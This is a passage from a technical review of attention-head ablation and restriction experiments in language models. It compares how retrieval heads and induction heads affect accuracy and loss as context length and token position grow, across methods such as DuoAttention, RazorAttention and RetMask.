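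They then adjusted several heads together. Reducing the output of the harmful heads by 10 percent raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32 to 56 percent, and strengthening the helpful ones by 10 percent as well raised it further. Finally, they trained one scaling factor for each of the model's 1,024 heads, using 50 artificial examples. The gains at different lengths illustrate the ceiling problem from the other side:

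| Context length | LongChat-7B, original (%) | LongChat-7B, scaled heads (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 tokens | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| 19,000 tokens | 84 | 98 | 14 |
| 23,000 tokens | 54 | 100 | 46 |
| 31,000 tokens | 32 | 80 | 48 |

The gain grew from 2 to 48 points, but 2 points was the most that could be gained at 9,000 tokens. The same method gained just 6 points in Mistral-7B at 31,000 tokens, where the model already scored 94 percent. These figures show that adjusting heads can restore a lot of lost accuracy in long texts, but not that the heads contribute less in short ones.

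### Training against a model without retrieval heads

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) addresses the question indirectly, by using ablation to improve models. Its method, RetMask, gives the same prompt to an intact model and to a copy with its retrieval heads masked (40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B), then trains the intact model to prefer its own reply to the copy's. If retrieval heads matter more as the context grows, one might expect the benefits of this training to grow with length too.

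The training used short texts. The Llama prompts averaged only 64 tokens, so the masked copy's replies must have been noticeably worse even when there was very little to retrieve. In one example, the prompt asked for an introduction to Chengdu Push Biotechnology, with its full name and address, all in a single sentence. With its retrieval heads masked, the model called the company "Chengdu" and left out part of the street name. With the same number of other heads masked, it reproduced both correctly. This example shows that retrieval heads can matter even when the name is only a few words back, but Ma and Okazaki chose it to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

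They evaluated the trained models on HELMET, a benchmark of seven kinds of long-context task. These are the gains over the original models, in points out of 100:

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.11 | 2.78 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 2.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.89 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.07 | 0.59 | not tested |
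| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.47 | not tested |

The gains don't grow steadily in any model. In Llama, the gain at 128,000 tokens is about the same as at 8,000, and in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct the gain shrinks as the text gets longer. Qwen3 and Olmo-3-7B-Think did somewhat better at the longer lengths, but the differences are small and each model had only one training run.

RetMask's advantage over a control trained against masked non-retrieval heads doesn't show a trend with context length either. In Llama, the advantage was 1.69 points at 8,000 tokens, 0.29 at 32,000 and 1.49 at 128,000. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, it stayed between 2.0 and 2.6 points at every length. The control also improves scores on individual tasks. For example, RetMask raised Llama's summarisation score at 128,000 tokens from 27.8 to 33.5, but the control raised it to 34.6, so that gain had little to do with retrieval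 heads.

These results are weaker evidence than ablating the heads at each context length, because training measures how much a model can improve, not how much it would lose without the heads. Llama may also respond strongly to the training because a small set of heads does most of its retrieval. Ma and Okazaki suggest that in models where more heads share retrieval, the unmasked heads compensate, so the replies with and without masking differ less and the model learns less from them.

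The averages also combine tasks with very different room for improvement. At 128,000 tokens, RetMask raised Llama's score for citing sources from 3.1 to 5.3 and its score for ranking passages from 13.7 to 18.2. Its score on the synthetic recall tasks, which most resemble a needle test, rose only 0.3 points, but it was already 95.1.

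## What is lost when a head can see only nearby text?

Removing a head takes away what it does with both nearby and distant words. A more selective intervention leaves the head working but lets it attend only to the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. With a window of 256 tokens, a retrieval head can still copy "copper lantern" from two sentences before the question, but not from forty pages earlier. If the restriction makes the model fail only in the second case, the head's contribution there depends on attending to distant text.

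Most of the evidence comes from work on saving memory by discarding the keys and values that restricted heads can't see. Researchers keep the first tokens because heads use them as attention sinks, and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes a catastrophic loss of performance without them.

### A gate on every head

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses training to decide which heads to restrict to the first and most recent tokens. If restricting a head this way significantly changes the model's output, the paper calls it a retrieval head, and it calls the others streaming heads. The original retrieval score is instead based on where a head attends as the model copies the needle, so a head can meet DuoAttention's definition without ever giving its largest attention weight to a needle token.

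During training, the model computes each head's output twice, once with the whole text and once with the window. A gate *α* between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{windowed attention}$$

Every gate starts at 1, which leaves the model intact, and training changes only the gates. The task is to repeat ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in a long text. Ordinary prose works less well because a model can predict most words from the few before them, so limiting a head to nearby text rarely causes errors.

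Training minimises the squared difference between the final hidden states of the gated and intact models on the passkey tokens, plus 0.05 times the sum of all the gates. Closing a gate completely lowers the second term by 0.05, so it reduces the total only if the first term rises by less than that. After 2,000 steps, Xiao and colleagues let the heads with the highest gate values attend to the whole text and restrict the others to the window.

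The penalty also affects redundant heads. If either of two heads can fetch a passkey alone, training can close one head's gate with little effect on the output. That head then counts as a streaming head, even though it can also retrieve.

### How many heads need the whole text?

Xiao and colleagues kept full attention for 25 percent of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 50 percent in Llama-3-8B. They chose these percentages, which don't measure how many heads need distant text. Both are far above the 3 to 6 percent of heads that Wu and colleagues classified as retrieval heads.

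The larger share in Llama-3-8B may partly reflect its design. Each group of four heads shares keys and values, so it has a single gate, and the model must keep the group's memory if any one head needs it. If 15 percent of heads needed distant text and were scattered at random, about 48 percent of the groups would contain at least one.

With these budgets, both models did about as well on the needle test as they did intact, Llama-3-8B in texts of up to about a million tokens. Xiao and colleagues report this as coloured grids of length and depth, which makes small losses hard to see. The averages on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, are more precise. Llama-3-8B scored 40.08 intact and 40.21 restricted, while Llama-2-7B fell from 37.52 to 34.49. Llama-2-7B's results varied by task, falling from 33.95 to 25.49 on English questions about documents from several fields but rising from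 47.98 to 50.44 on HotpotQA.

The restriction was also looser than a 256-token window suggests. The model read the text in chunks of 32,000 tokens, and the streaming heads discarded old keys and values only after each chunk. Within a chunk, they could apparently attend to all earlier tokens. In texts shorter than a chunk, the window would have affected mainly the answer and the last 50 tokens of the input, which Xiao and colleagues processed as if the model were generating them.

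On short tasks, restricting half of the head groups in Llama-3-70B barely lowered accuracy, from 79.38 to 79.35 percent on MMLU and from 47.85 to 47.09 percent on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The restricted heads could see only 80 tokens on MBPP. When every head kept just the first and most recent tokens, with the same total memory, accuracy on MBPP fell to 5.57 percent. So some heads need text outside the window even in short prompts.

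### Echo heads and induction heads

In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) choose heads without training or a needle. Like Olsson and colleagues, they give the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, in this case 2,500 tokens repeated four times.

Tang and colleagues look for induction heads, which attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and what they call echo heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence itself. They score each head by how much weight it gives to each target, and keep the full context for the top 14 percent of heads by induction score and the top 1 percent by echo score. The other heads see the first four tokens and either the last 4,000 tokens or the last fifth of the text, whichever is longer. In a long text, the model therefore stores about 32 percent of its keys and values: all of them for the protected 15 percent of heads,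 and about a fifth of them for the rest.

Needle accuracy in Qwen1.5-7B depended on how many induction heads kept the full context:

| Heads with the full context | Needle score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1% echo, 5% induction | 69.54 |
| 1% echo, 8% induction | 78.40 |
| 1% echo, 11% induction | 84.55 |
| 1% echo, 14% induction | 86.59 |
| All heads | 87.05 |

The first extra 3 percent of heads added nearly 9 points, while the last 3 percent added only 2. A small group of heads evidently accounts for much of the performance, but several percent more still contribute.

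Protecting the echo heads, only 1 percent of the total, also made a large difference in Llama-2-7B-80K. Tang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may depend on them. This is uncertain because the earlier head in the usual induction circuit attends to the token just before the current one, not to a distant copy of the current token. Echo heads might instead help the model match "vault" in the question to "vault" in the needle.

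In a test on questions about long documents, every unprotected head in Qwen1.5-7B kept only the last 4,000 tokens. The intact model scored 46.94 percent. Restricting every head lowered the score to 40.81, a loss of about 6 points. Protecting the retrieval heads raised it to 45.48, recovering roughly three quarters of the loss, while protecting random heads gave 40.70.

RazorAttention discards keys and values only after the model has read the prompt. If the prompt already contains the question, every head can attend from the question to the needle before the restriction begins. DuoAttention also restricts heads between chunks while the model reads, so it is a stricter test for texts longer than one chunk.

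Some models limit the reach of their heads without any intervention. ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE, subtracts a penalty from each attention logit that grows in proportion to distance, with a different slope *l* for each head. If *B* is the largest value that the dot product of query and key can reach, Tang and colleagues estimate the distance at which a token's weight falls below a small value *ε* as

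$$L = \frac{B - \ln \varepsilon}{l}$$

For example, if *B* were 20 and *ε* were 0.001, a head with a slope of 1/2 would reach about 54 tokens, and one with a slope of 1/256 about 6,900. Trimming each head's memory to its estimated reach barely changed the average LongBench score of Baichuan2-13B, an ALiBi model (36.41 before and 36.45 after).

### Restricting more and more heads

Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, choose heads from the model's weights alone. A head's query and key matrices combine into one matrix, which determines which features of the current token match which features of an earlier one. Some heads have a few strong matches and others have many weak ones. If *p* is each match's share of the total strength, the effective rank measures how spread out they are:

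$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

It is 1 if a single match has all the strength, and 128 if 128 matches are equally strong. Heads with a low effective rank tend to attend farther back, so Yang and colleagues let them keep the whole text. They restricted the other half of the groups in Llama-3.1-8B to the first 128 and last 256 tokens, then compared this with restricting a random half and the low-rank half:

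| LongBench tasks | Intact | High-rank half restricted | Random half restricted | Low-rank half restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 48.65 | 47.55 | 30.89 | 23.31 |
| Artificial retrieval and counting | 67.43 | 64.95 | 31.83 | 8.84 |
| Completing code | 52.79 | 54.58 | 52.88 | 47.84 |

Restricting a random half of the heads to nearby text did a lot of damage, whereas removing random heads often did little in the earlier experiments. This is because a random half includes about half of the retrieval heads, while fifty random heads out of a thousand include only a few. Code scores changed little even in the worst case, presumably because the next line of code depends mostly on the lines just before it.

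Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, search for combinations of heads that they can restrict together. They start with small searches in each layer to find out which layers tolerate restriction, then search for heads across several layers at once. The restricted heads see a window of 1,024 tokens. These are the scores for two Qwen3 models, with the needle results averaged over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

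| Heads restricted (%) | 8B, needle | 8B, LongBench | 14B, needle | 14B, LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 57.1 | 99.6 | 58.4 |
| 25 | 98.9 | 52.2 | 99.2 | 56.2 |
| 50 | 90.3 | 41.8 | 94.0 | 47.0 |
| 75 | 72.7 | 31.6 | 83.6 | 38.0 |
| 87.5 | 42.5 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 36.1 |

The choice of heads matters at least as much as their number. Restricting every head in a quarter of the layers, spaced evenly through the 8B model, lowered its needle score to 72.9. The best search result scored about the same with three quarters of the heads restricted. Ghaddar and colleagues describe only a window of recent tokens. If the restricted heads also lost access to the first tokens, some of the damage could come from losing the attention sink.

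The best heads to restrict also depended on how many were restricted. In the 8B model, 26 percent of the heads restricted at the 25 percent level kept their full context at the 50 percent level. If the two sets had been chosen independently, about 50 percent would have. Ghaddar and colleagues argue that restricting some heads changes how much the model needs others. But their search tests only a small fraction of possible combinations, so it might also find different sets that work about equally well.

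Training can reduce a model's need for access to distant text. With 75 percent of heads restricted to nearby text, further training on 2.5 billion tokens almost restored both models' needle scores, though a gap remained on LongBench. The drop in scores before that training therefore measures how much the existing model relies on those heads, not how many such heads the task requires. *CoWindow Attention* (2026) proposes a design in which no head sees the whole text. Every head sees the first and most recent tokens, and each layer divides the remaining tokens among its heads.

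### What a window spares

Removing a whole head can't show whether a model fails because the head no longer reaches distant text or because the model has lost something else the head does. Bayram's needle test used depths from 10 to 90 percent. In a 1,024-token text, a needle at 90 percent is about 100 tokens before the question. OLMo-2-7B got every answer wrong without its retrieval heads, so it must have failed on these nearby needles too. Limiting the same heads to a 256-token window would have left those needles within range.

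A window also lets the head keep helping with grammar, or with a pattern that began a few words earlier. When the needle is outside the window, a typical retrieval head can attend to the attention sink instead and write almost nothing, much as if the experimenter had set its output to zero. But a head that normally spreads its attention over the whole text has to shift the weight it gave distant tokens to those still in the window, and may write something the later layers rarely receive.

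RazorAttention replaces the tokens each restricted head discards with a single "compensation token". This token has their average key and average value, and the method counts it once for each token it replaces. Without it, needle accuracy fell clearly even when the retrieval heads kept the full context. The average contains very little of the needle, so the compensation token may help mainly by keeping nearby tokens from receiving too much weight.

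Removing heads and restricting them to nearby text can also identify different heads as important. If the model needs a head only for nearby text, removing it hurts the model but restricting it does not. Restricting a head that gathers information from distant passages while the model reads can hurt the model, even if that head never copies a needle token into the answer. In a passkey test on Mistral-7B, choosing heads by DuoAttention's gates preserved accuracy much better than choosing them by where they attend.

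Restricting a head to nearby text doesn't always cut the model off from distant text, because each layer can pass information further along. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* notes that after *l* layers with a window of *w* tokens, information can come from as far as *l* times *w* tokens away. With 32 layers and a window of 256, that is 8,192 tokens. Models that haven't trained with windows seem to relay information badly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.86 on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, when Yang and colleagues restricted a quarter of its heads, and 13.53 when they restricted all of them.

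### Moving the needle in a text of fixed length

An experimenter can vary distance alone by keeping the text at 8,000 tokens and moving the needle. With a 256-token window, the restricted heads can attend to the needle only at depths above about 97 percent. On a grid of eleven evenly spaced depths, only the last falls inside the window, so the grid mostly compares distances that the heads can't reach.

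A more useful series would place the needle 100, 200, 300, 600 and 5,000 tokens before the question. If the heads matter only because they reach distant text, the damage should begin between 200 and 300 tokens. Widening the window to 512 tokens should then move that point to between 300 and 600. The experimenter would also need to test the intact model at each position, since some positions may be harder even with every head working normally. Repeating the series with the heads removed entirely would show whether they also matter for nearby text, because any damage at 100 tokens can't be due to the needle lying beyond the window.

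Adding filler to the start of the text is a separate test. If the needle stays 100 tokens before the question, the restricted heads still see the needle and the same recent tokens, however long the text becomes. Any extra difficulty must therefore come mainly through the unrestricted heads.

Published results come close to this design but don't complete it. Yang and colleagues hid passkeys at depths of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent in texts of 32,000 tokens while restricting more and more heads in Llama-3.1-8B to a window of nearby text. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they restricted low-rank heads first, and hardly changed when they started with high-rank heads. The results can't show at what distance the damage begins, because they pool all four depths and even the nearest passkey was more than 6,000 tokens from the end, about 25 times the length of the window.

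Varying the window gives a better idea. These are Yang and colleagues' scores on Qasper, where the restricted heads in Llama-3.1-8B also kept the first 128 tokens:

| Recent tokens visible | 25% of heads restricted | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 43.97 | 43.15 | 37.01 | 10.13 |
| 256 | 43.86 | 43.34 | 39.20 | 13.53 |
| 512 | 44.53 | 43.54 | 42.95 | 17.41 |

Window length made little difference when half of the heads or fewer were restricted. With 75 percent restricted, widening the window from 128 to 512 tokens recovered almost 6 points. Some of the additional restricted heads apparently need text from a few hundred tokens back, but not the whole paper. Dividing heads into only "retrieval" and "streaming" leaves out this middle group.

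A head's reach seems fairly stable as texts grow. Yang and colleagues found that the pattern of average attention distances across the heads of Qwen2.5-7B stayed largely the same from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that retrieval heads differ greatly in how many tokens they need to cover 90 percent of their attention. These token counts grow with the text, but the heads' ranking remains stable. These findings make it more reasonable to restrict the same heads at several lengths, although attention patterns can't show whether the model relies on each head equally at every length.

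### When no damage is the goal

A benchmark that needs little distant text can hide the damage done by compressing a model's memory. When every head in Qwen1.5-7B was limited to its last 4,000 tokens, the model still kept 87 percent of its unrestricted score on Tang and colleagues' document questions. Losing a retrieval head's view of distant text could therefore have lowered the score by at most 6 points.

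The measure of success can also hide losses. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) compares methods by their "critical KV footprint", the smallest share of the memory with which a model keeps 90 percent of its full performance. By this measure, heads can count as dispensable even if restricting them lowers the score by almost a tenth, though the threshold is sensible for engineering. The footprint also varies by task, so a single figure isn't enough to determine how many heads a model needs.

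Needle scores are especially likely to look good because researchers often choose the heads with the same kind of test. Xiao and colleagues trained their gates on passkeys, and Ghaddar and colleagues searched for heads they could restrict while preserving needle accuracy. In Qwen3-30B, restricting a quarter of the heads lowered the needle score only slightly, from 99.4 to 97.5, but lowered the LongBench average from 54.9 to 46.2.

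## Do induction heads matter more later in a text?

Needle tests measure whether a model can retrieve one planted fact. Researchers can also study the effect of context length by measuring how well a model predicts every token of ordinary text and comparing early tokens with late ones. Late tokens are easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to draw on. If induction heads provide part of that advantage, removing them should worsen predictions more late in a text than early.

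### The loss at token 500

Olsson and colleagues made this comparison in 2022, with contexts of 512 tokens. They measured the loss, which is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their score for context use is the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify the language and type of document, so the score mostly reflects how much the next 450 tokens improve prediction. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

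In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.5 at token 50 and 3.1 at token 500, which gives a score of −0.4. Without its induction heads, the losses are 3.6 and 3.45, and the score is −0.15. Ablation has added 0.1 to the early loss and 0.35 to the late one, and the score has changed by the difference, 0.25:

$$\text{change in score} = (\text{ablated} - \text{intact})_{500} - (\text{ablated} - \text{intact})_{50}$$

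This is the interaction between ablation and load, with position in the text as the load and loss as the measure instead of accuracy. Loss is also less prone to ceiling effects.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced context use. The researchers consider the evidence strong that induction heads provide most of the context use in models made only of attention layers. They are less sure about small models that also contain MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

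Olsson and colleagues' evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Induction heads form early in training, at the same point that the models' use of context suddenly improves. The researchers hypothesize that in large models these heads also complete approximate patterns, in which the earlier words only resemble the current ones, but they note that other explanations could account for the correlations.

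### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

To remove induction heads, an experimenter first has to find them. The usual test measures prefix matching on a sequence of *N* random tokens, repeated once. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, turn this into an induction score by averaging the head's attention to the right token over the second half:

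$$\text{induction score} = \frac{w_{N+1,\,2} + w_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + w_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where *w* is an attention weight, and its subscripts give the position of the current token and the position that the head attends to. With *N* = 5, the model might read "G R D B T G R D B T". At the second "G", the head should attend to the first "R", four places back. A head that always puts all its weight on the right token scores 1.

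*N* determines how far back the head has to attend. Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000 tokens, while others use as few as 50. As with retrieval heads, a list of induction heads identified at one distance may leave out heads that matter at another.

### Damage over 4,096 positions

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) tracked the damage over much longer texts. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The dense baseline is an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates its middle four until it also has 36. The looped model runs an eight-layer block twice in each pass, so it has 28 different layers but the same effective depth.

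Kapl and colleagues compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists several English words with their German translations, for example, a function-vector head passes on something like "translate into German". To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in such prompts and then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts. The more this restored the right answer, the higher the head's score. To find induction heads, they used a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once.

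Some heads score high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Kapl and colleagues excluded the top 2 percent of function-vector heads before choosing induction heads, and vice versa. They then replaced the outputs of 9 percent of the heads (51 of 576) with each head's average output on ordinary text. They measured the loss at every position in 10,000 educational web documents, each long enough to fill all 4,096 positions. Every document contributes to both the early and late averages, so a change in the type of text can't explain a difference between them.

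Apart from the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more damage early in the text than removing induction heads. The damage from removing function-vector heads then mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger in the grown and looped models.

This crossover didn't happen in the dense baseline, where function-vector heads remained more important. But removing induction heads lowered the baseline's context-use score. Kapl and colleagues compute this score from short windows around tokens 50 and 500, so the damage must have been greater in the later window. In an ordinary transformer, induction heads therefore seem to matter more as the text goes on, but they don't overtake function-vector heads within 4,096 tokens.

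The grown model may depend more on induction heads because it has copies of them. Its twelve strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the twelve descend from two of those four. The duplicated layers train independently after each copy, but most of these heads keep their early behaviour.

Each comparison removes the same number of heads, so the levelling-off for function-vector heads is a partial control. It shows that removing 51 important heads doesn't automatically do more harm late in a text. Kapl and colleagues also removed random sets of heads when measuring the context-use score, but they don't describe a random-head control for the curves over all positions. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference between the three models could be due to chance in training.

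They also point out that a change in the context-use score can come from either window. During training, the score got worse in all three models because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later tokens. A model can therefore get better at predicting both kinds of token and still appear to use context less. The loss at each position avoids this ambiguity.

### More opportunities to copy

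Later in an ordinary text, an induction head has more chances to be useful because more words and phrases have already occurred. This makes position different from the load in a needle test, where a longer text makes the same fact harder to find. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the collection that Kapl and colleagues used for their test documents, appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

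So the average damage can grow even if each act of copying stays equally easy. Suppose that removing induction heads adds 0.5 to the loss on tokens the model can copy and nothing to the loss on others. If 20 percent of tokens are copyable near the start and 60 percent near the end, the average damage rises from 0.1 to 0.3, even though the damage per copyable token stays the same.

The copied phrase may also be close by. A name at position 4,000 may have last appeared at position 3,950, only 50 tokens earlier. The growth that Kapl and colleagues found is good evidence that induction heads contribute more to predictions later in a document, but it doesn't show that their contribution grows with the distance to the copied phrase.

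An experimenter could separate these two explanations by finding every token that continues an earlier phrase and sorting them by how far back the phrase last occurred. If the damage at a fixed distance is the same at position 500 and position 4,000, the overall growth comes from having more to copy. If the damage is larger at position 4,000, the heads matter more when they have a longer text to search.

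### Task heads and few-shot prompts

"In-context learning" also commonly refers to learning from a few-shot prompt, which gives a model several solved examples and then a new case. Somewhat different heads matter for this kind of learning. Kapl and colleagues report that Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads. Many of these heads behave like induction heads earlier in training.

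Kapl and colleagues found the same ordering when they gave their own models ten examples for each of 19 tasks, such as capitalising the first letter of a word or translating from English to German. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot scores more than removing induction heads did in all three models, but removing induction heads did more damage to the context-use score. The choice of measure could therefore change which type of head a researcher considers more important.

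Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had reported that removing induction heads hurts few-shot performance much more than removing random heads. Both findings can be true, partly because the two types of head overlap. If an experimenter removes the heads with the highest induction scores, including any that also carry the task representation, some of the damage may come from losing that representation.

The difference may also explain why the two curves have different shapes. Once a model has identified the kind of text, another thousand tokens may add little information about it, but each new passage adds names and phrases that an induction head can copy later. This is only a plausible explanation, because the few-shot ablations always used ten examples and so didn't test whether either type of head matters more with more examples.

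### Continuing with the next item

Bajaj and colleagues tested whether models behave like people reciting a list, who may respond to an item from the middle with the item that came after it. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of each possible continuation. They repeated this with 5,000 orders to average out any links in meaning between the words.

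These are the probabilities the instruction-tuned models gave to the next word in the list. Removing one random head should change little, so the first column is close to normal.

| Model | 1 random head removed (%) | 100 induction heads removed (%) | 100 random heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 | 1.42 | 6.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
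| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Removing induction heads weakened the tendency to continue the list in the first three models, while removing random heads strengthened it. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally suppress this tendency. But the tendency was weak even before any heads were removed. Llama started below 0.2 percent, the probability each word would get from an even guess among the 500.

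The induction scores in this study also look strangely high. Each model's average over all its heads is between 0.26 and 0.54, so a typical head would be putting a quarter to a half of its attention on one particular token among more than a thousand. That seems inconsistent with the finding that many heads attend mostly to the first token. Godey and Artzi, who count any head above 0.3 as an induction head, found only 13 to 15 of them in each of their ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models on a short sequence. The ranking that Bajaj and colleagues used may therefore be less reliable than their ablation results suggest.

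In their second test, the model had to copy a whole list in order. The prompt contained nine lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and then a tenth list for the model to copy. This is hard for a head that matches only the current letter. Each list uses 14 of the same 25 letters, so a given letter has appeared in about five of the nine earlier lists and again in their copies, usually followed by a different letter in each list. The score is the probability that the model, after writing one letter, writes the next one in the list.

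| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With 50 heads removed, the difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads is large in three of the four models. With 100 removed, scores in the random control also collapse in most of them, so the comparison is much less informative. The results are also noisy. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads lowered the score to 0.46, a larger drop than from removing 50. Bajaj and colleagues left out Mistral and Gemma because they didn't reliably learn the task.

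Both tests show that induction heads help models keep items in order, but neither varies the load. The repeated word always came from the middle of a list of 500, and the prompts with letters always had ten short lists.

### Overlapping episodes

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), another study by the same team, came closer to a test under load. The team placed five short episodes in a prompt, with 200 random tokens between consecutive episodes. Each episode consisted of a unique cue, a token that all five shared, and a unique target. In their notation, the episodes might be "BAH", "CAF", "XAM", "GAD" and "RAP". If the prompt then ended with "XA", the correct continuation would be "M".

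A head that matched only the shared "A" would have five equally good places to read from. The other four episodes are distractors, and the model needs the cue before the "A" to pick the right one. Intact transformers usually gave the right target the highest probability, with smaller peaks for the other episodes' targets. In several models, the right target stood out more when its episode was near the end of the prompt.

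Removing induction heads often flattened this pattern. The right target no longer stood out, and the probability spread over the targets of several episodes. So the heads seem to help the model choose the right episode as well as copy from it. Removing random heads usually had a weaker effect, although removing 50 or 100 of them sometimes changed the pattern considerably. Bajaj and colleagues present this result as plots and don't compare the size of the damage for early and late episodes, so it doesn't show whether distance makes the heads more important.

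They do give figures for a simpler test, in which one token recurs several times with a different successor each time. Across four models, with four different numbers of heads removed, removing induction heads lowered the probability of the successors more than removing random heads did in 13 of 16 cases. The differences were tiny, with a median of 0.0035 percentage points. The largest was 0.023 points, in Llama, where the successors had a probability of only about 0.1 percent to start with.

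Models without ordinary attention also tend to continue with the next item. Bajaj and colleagues found this in Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, two state-space models, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. In most cases, disabling the 5 to 10 percent of internal channels that contributed most to the behaviour weakened it more than disabling random channels did. Induction heads are therefore only one of the ways a model can continue a pattern.

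### Copying from farther back

Godey and Artzi directly varied the distance over which models had to copy. They gave models a sequence of random tokens repeated once and measured the loss on the second half, where every token can be predicted by copying. In their ordinary models, the loss rose as the sequence got longer. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, where each token in the second half repeats the one 1,024 places back, the full-attention model had a loss of 13.8.

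A loss of 13.8 is worse than guessing, since it corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in a million. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, or about one in 49,000. The model must therefore have put its probability on the wrong tokens, even though the sequence was well within the length of the texts it had trained on.

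The longer sequence increases both the distance to the earlier copy and the number of other tokens the head could attend to instead. But hardly any token has conflicting successors in the first half, because only about ten pairs would be identical among 1,024 tokens drawn at random from such a large vocabulary.

Godey and Artzi didn't remove any heads, so the failure could have several causes. The induction heads may not find the right token, or they may find it but the rest of the model may fail to turn their output into a prediction. Godey and Artzi favour an output-side explanation, arguing that the final layer, which converts the model's internal vector into scores for the whole vocabulary, discards most of the training signal and so makes copying hard to learn.

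The proposed solution is an extra component that points to an earlier token and copies it directly into the prediction. Full-attention models with this component repeated the sequence almost perfectly at every length. On a sequence of 128 tokens, they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. The new component apparently does much of the copying that induction heads would otherwise do.

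This complicates the prediction that induction heads matter more at greater distances. If an intact model can't copy from 1,024 tokens back, removing its induction heads can do little further harm at that distance. The damage might grow with distance at first and then shrink as the intact model begins to fail. Kapl and colleagues saw no such decline in their averages over ordinary text, but many of the phrases their models could copy were probably much closer than 1,024 tokens.

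### Single heads and whole layers

Some results suggest that individual induction heads matter less than their scores imply. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the strongest induction head from small GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and tested how well they completed a copied sequence. He compared the effect with that of removing each of 24 random heads.

The top head clearly mattered in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, where the damage was 9.6 and 4.3 standard deviations above the average for random heads. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not statistically significant. The top head in every model scored had an induction score of at least 0.87, so a head can match the induction pattern closely without the model depending much on it.

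The obvious explanation is that the induction heads are redundant. The result also depends on what is measured, since removing a single head from GPT-2 small did change Huang's log-probabilities.

Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole MLP from the same layer as the top head, which damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. This is a reason not to credit attention alone, but the two removals aren't directly comparable because an MLP processes everything that passes through its layer. Removing it may disrupt copying even if the MLP does none of the copying itself.

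He found some evidence that the damage from removing a head is more specific. Removing the top induction head from Pythia-160M impaired copying but left the model just as good at telling real words from impossible strings of letters. He did not run this check for the MLPs. The study is a single-author preprint on small models, and it tests whether one head matters at all, not whether it matters more later in a text.

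### How far induction heads are also retrieval heads

Induction heads and retrieval heads clearly overlap in function, and RazorAttention preserved most of a model's needle accuracy by protecting mainly its induction heads. It is less clear how many heads belong to both groups, because the studies described here rank heads by one score or the other, and the number would depend on the threshold chosen for each score.

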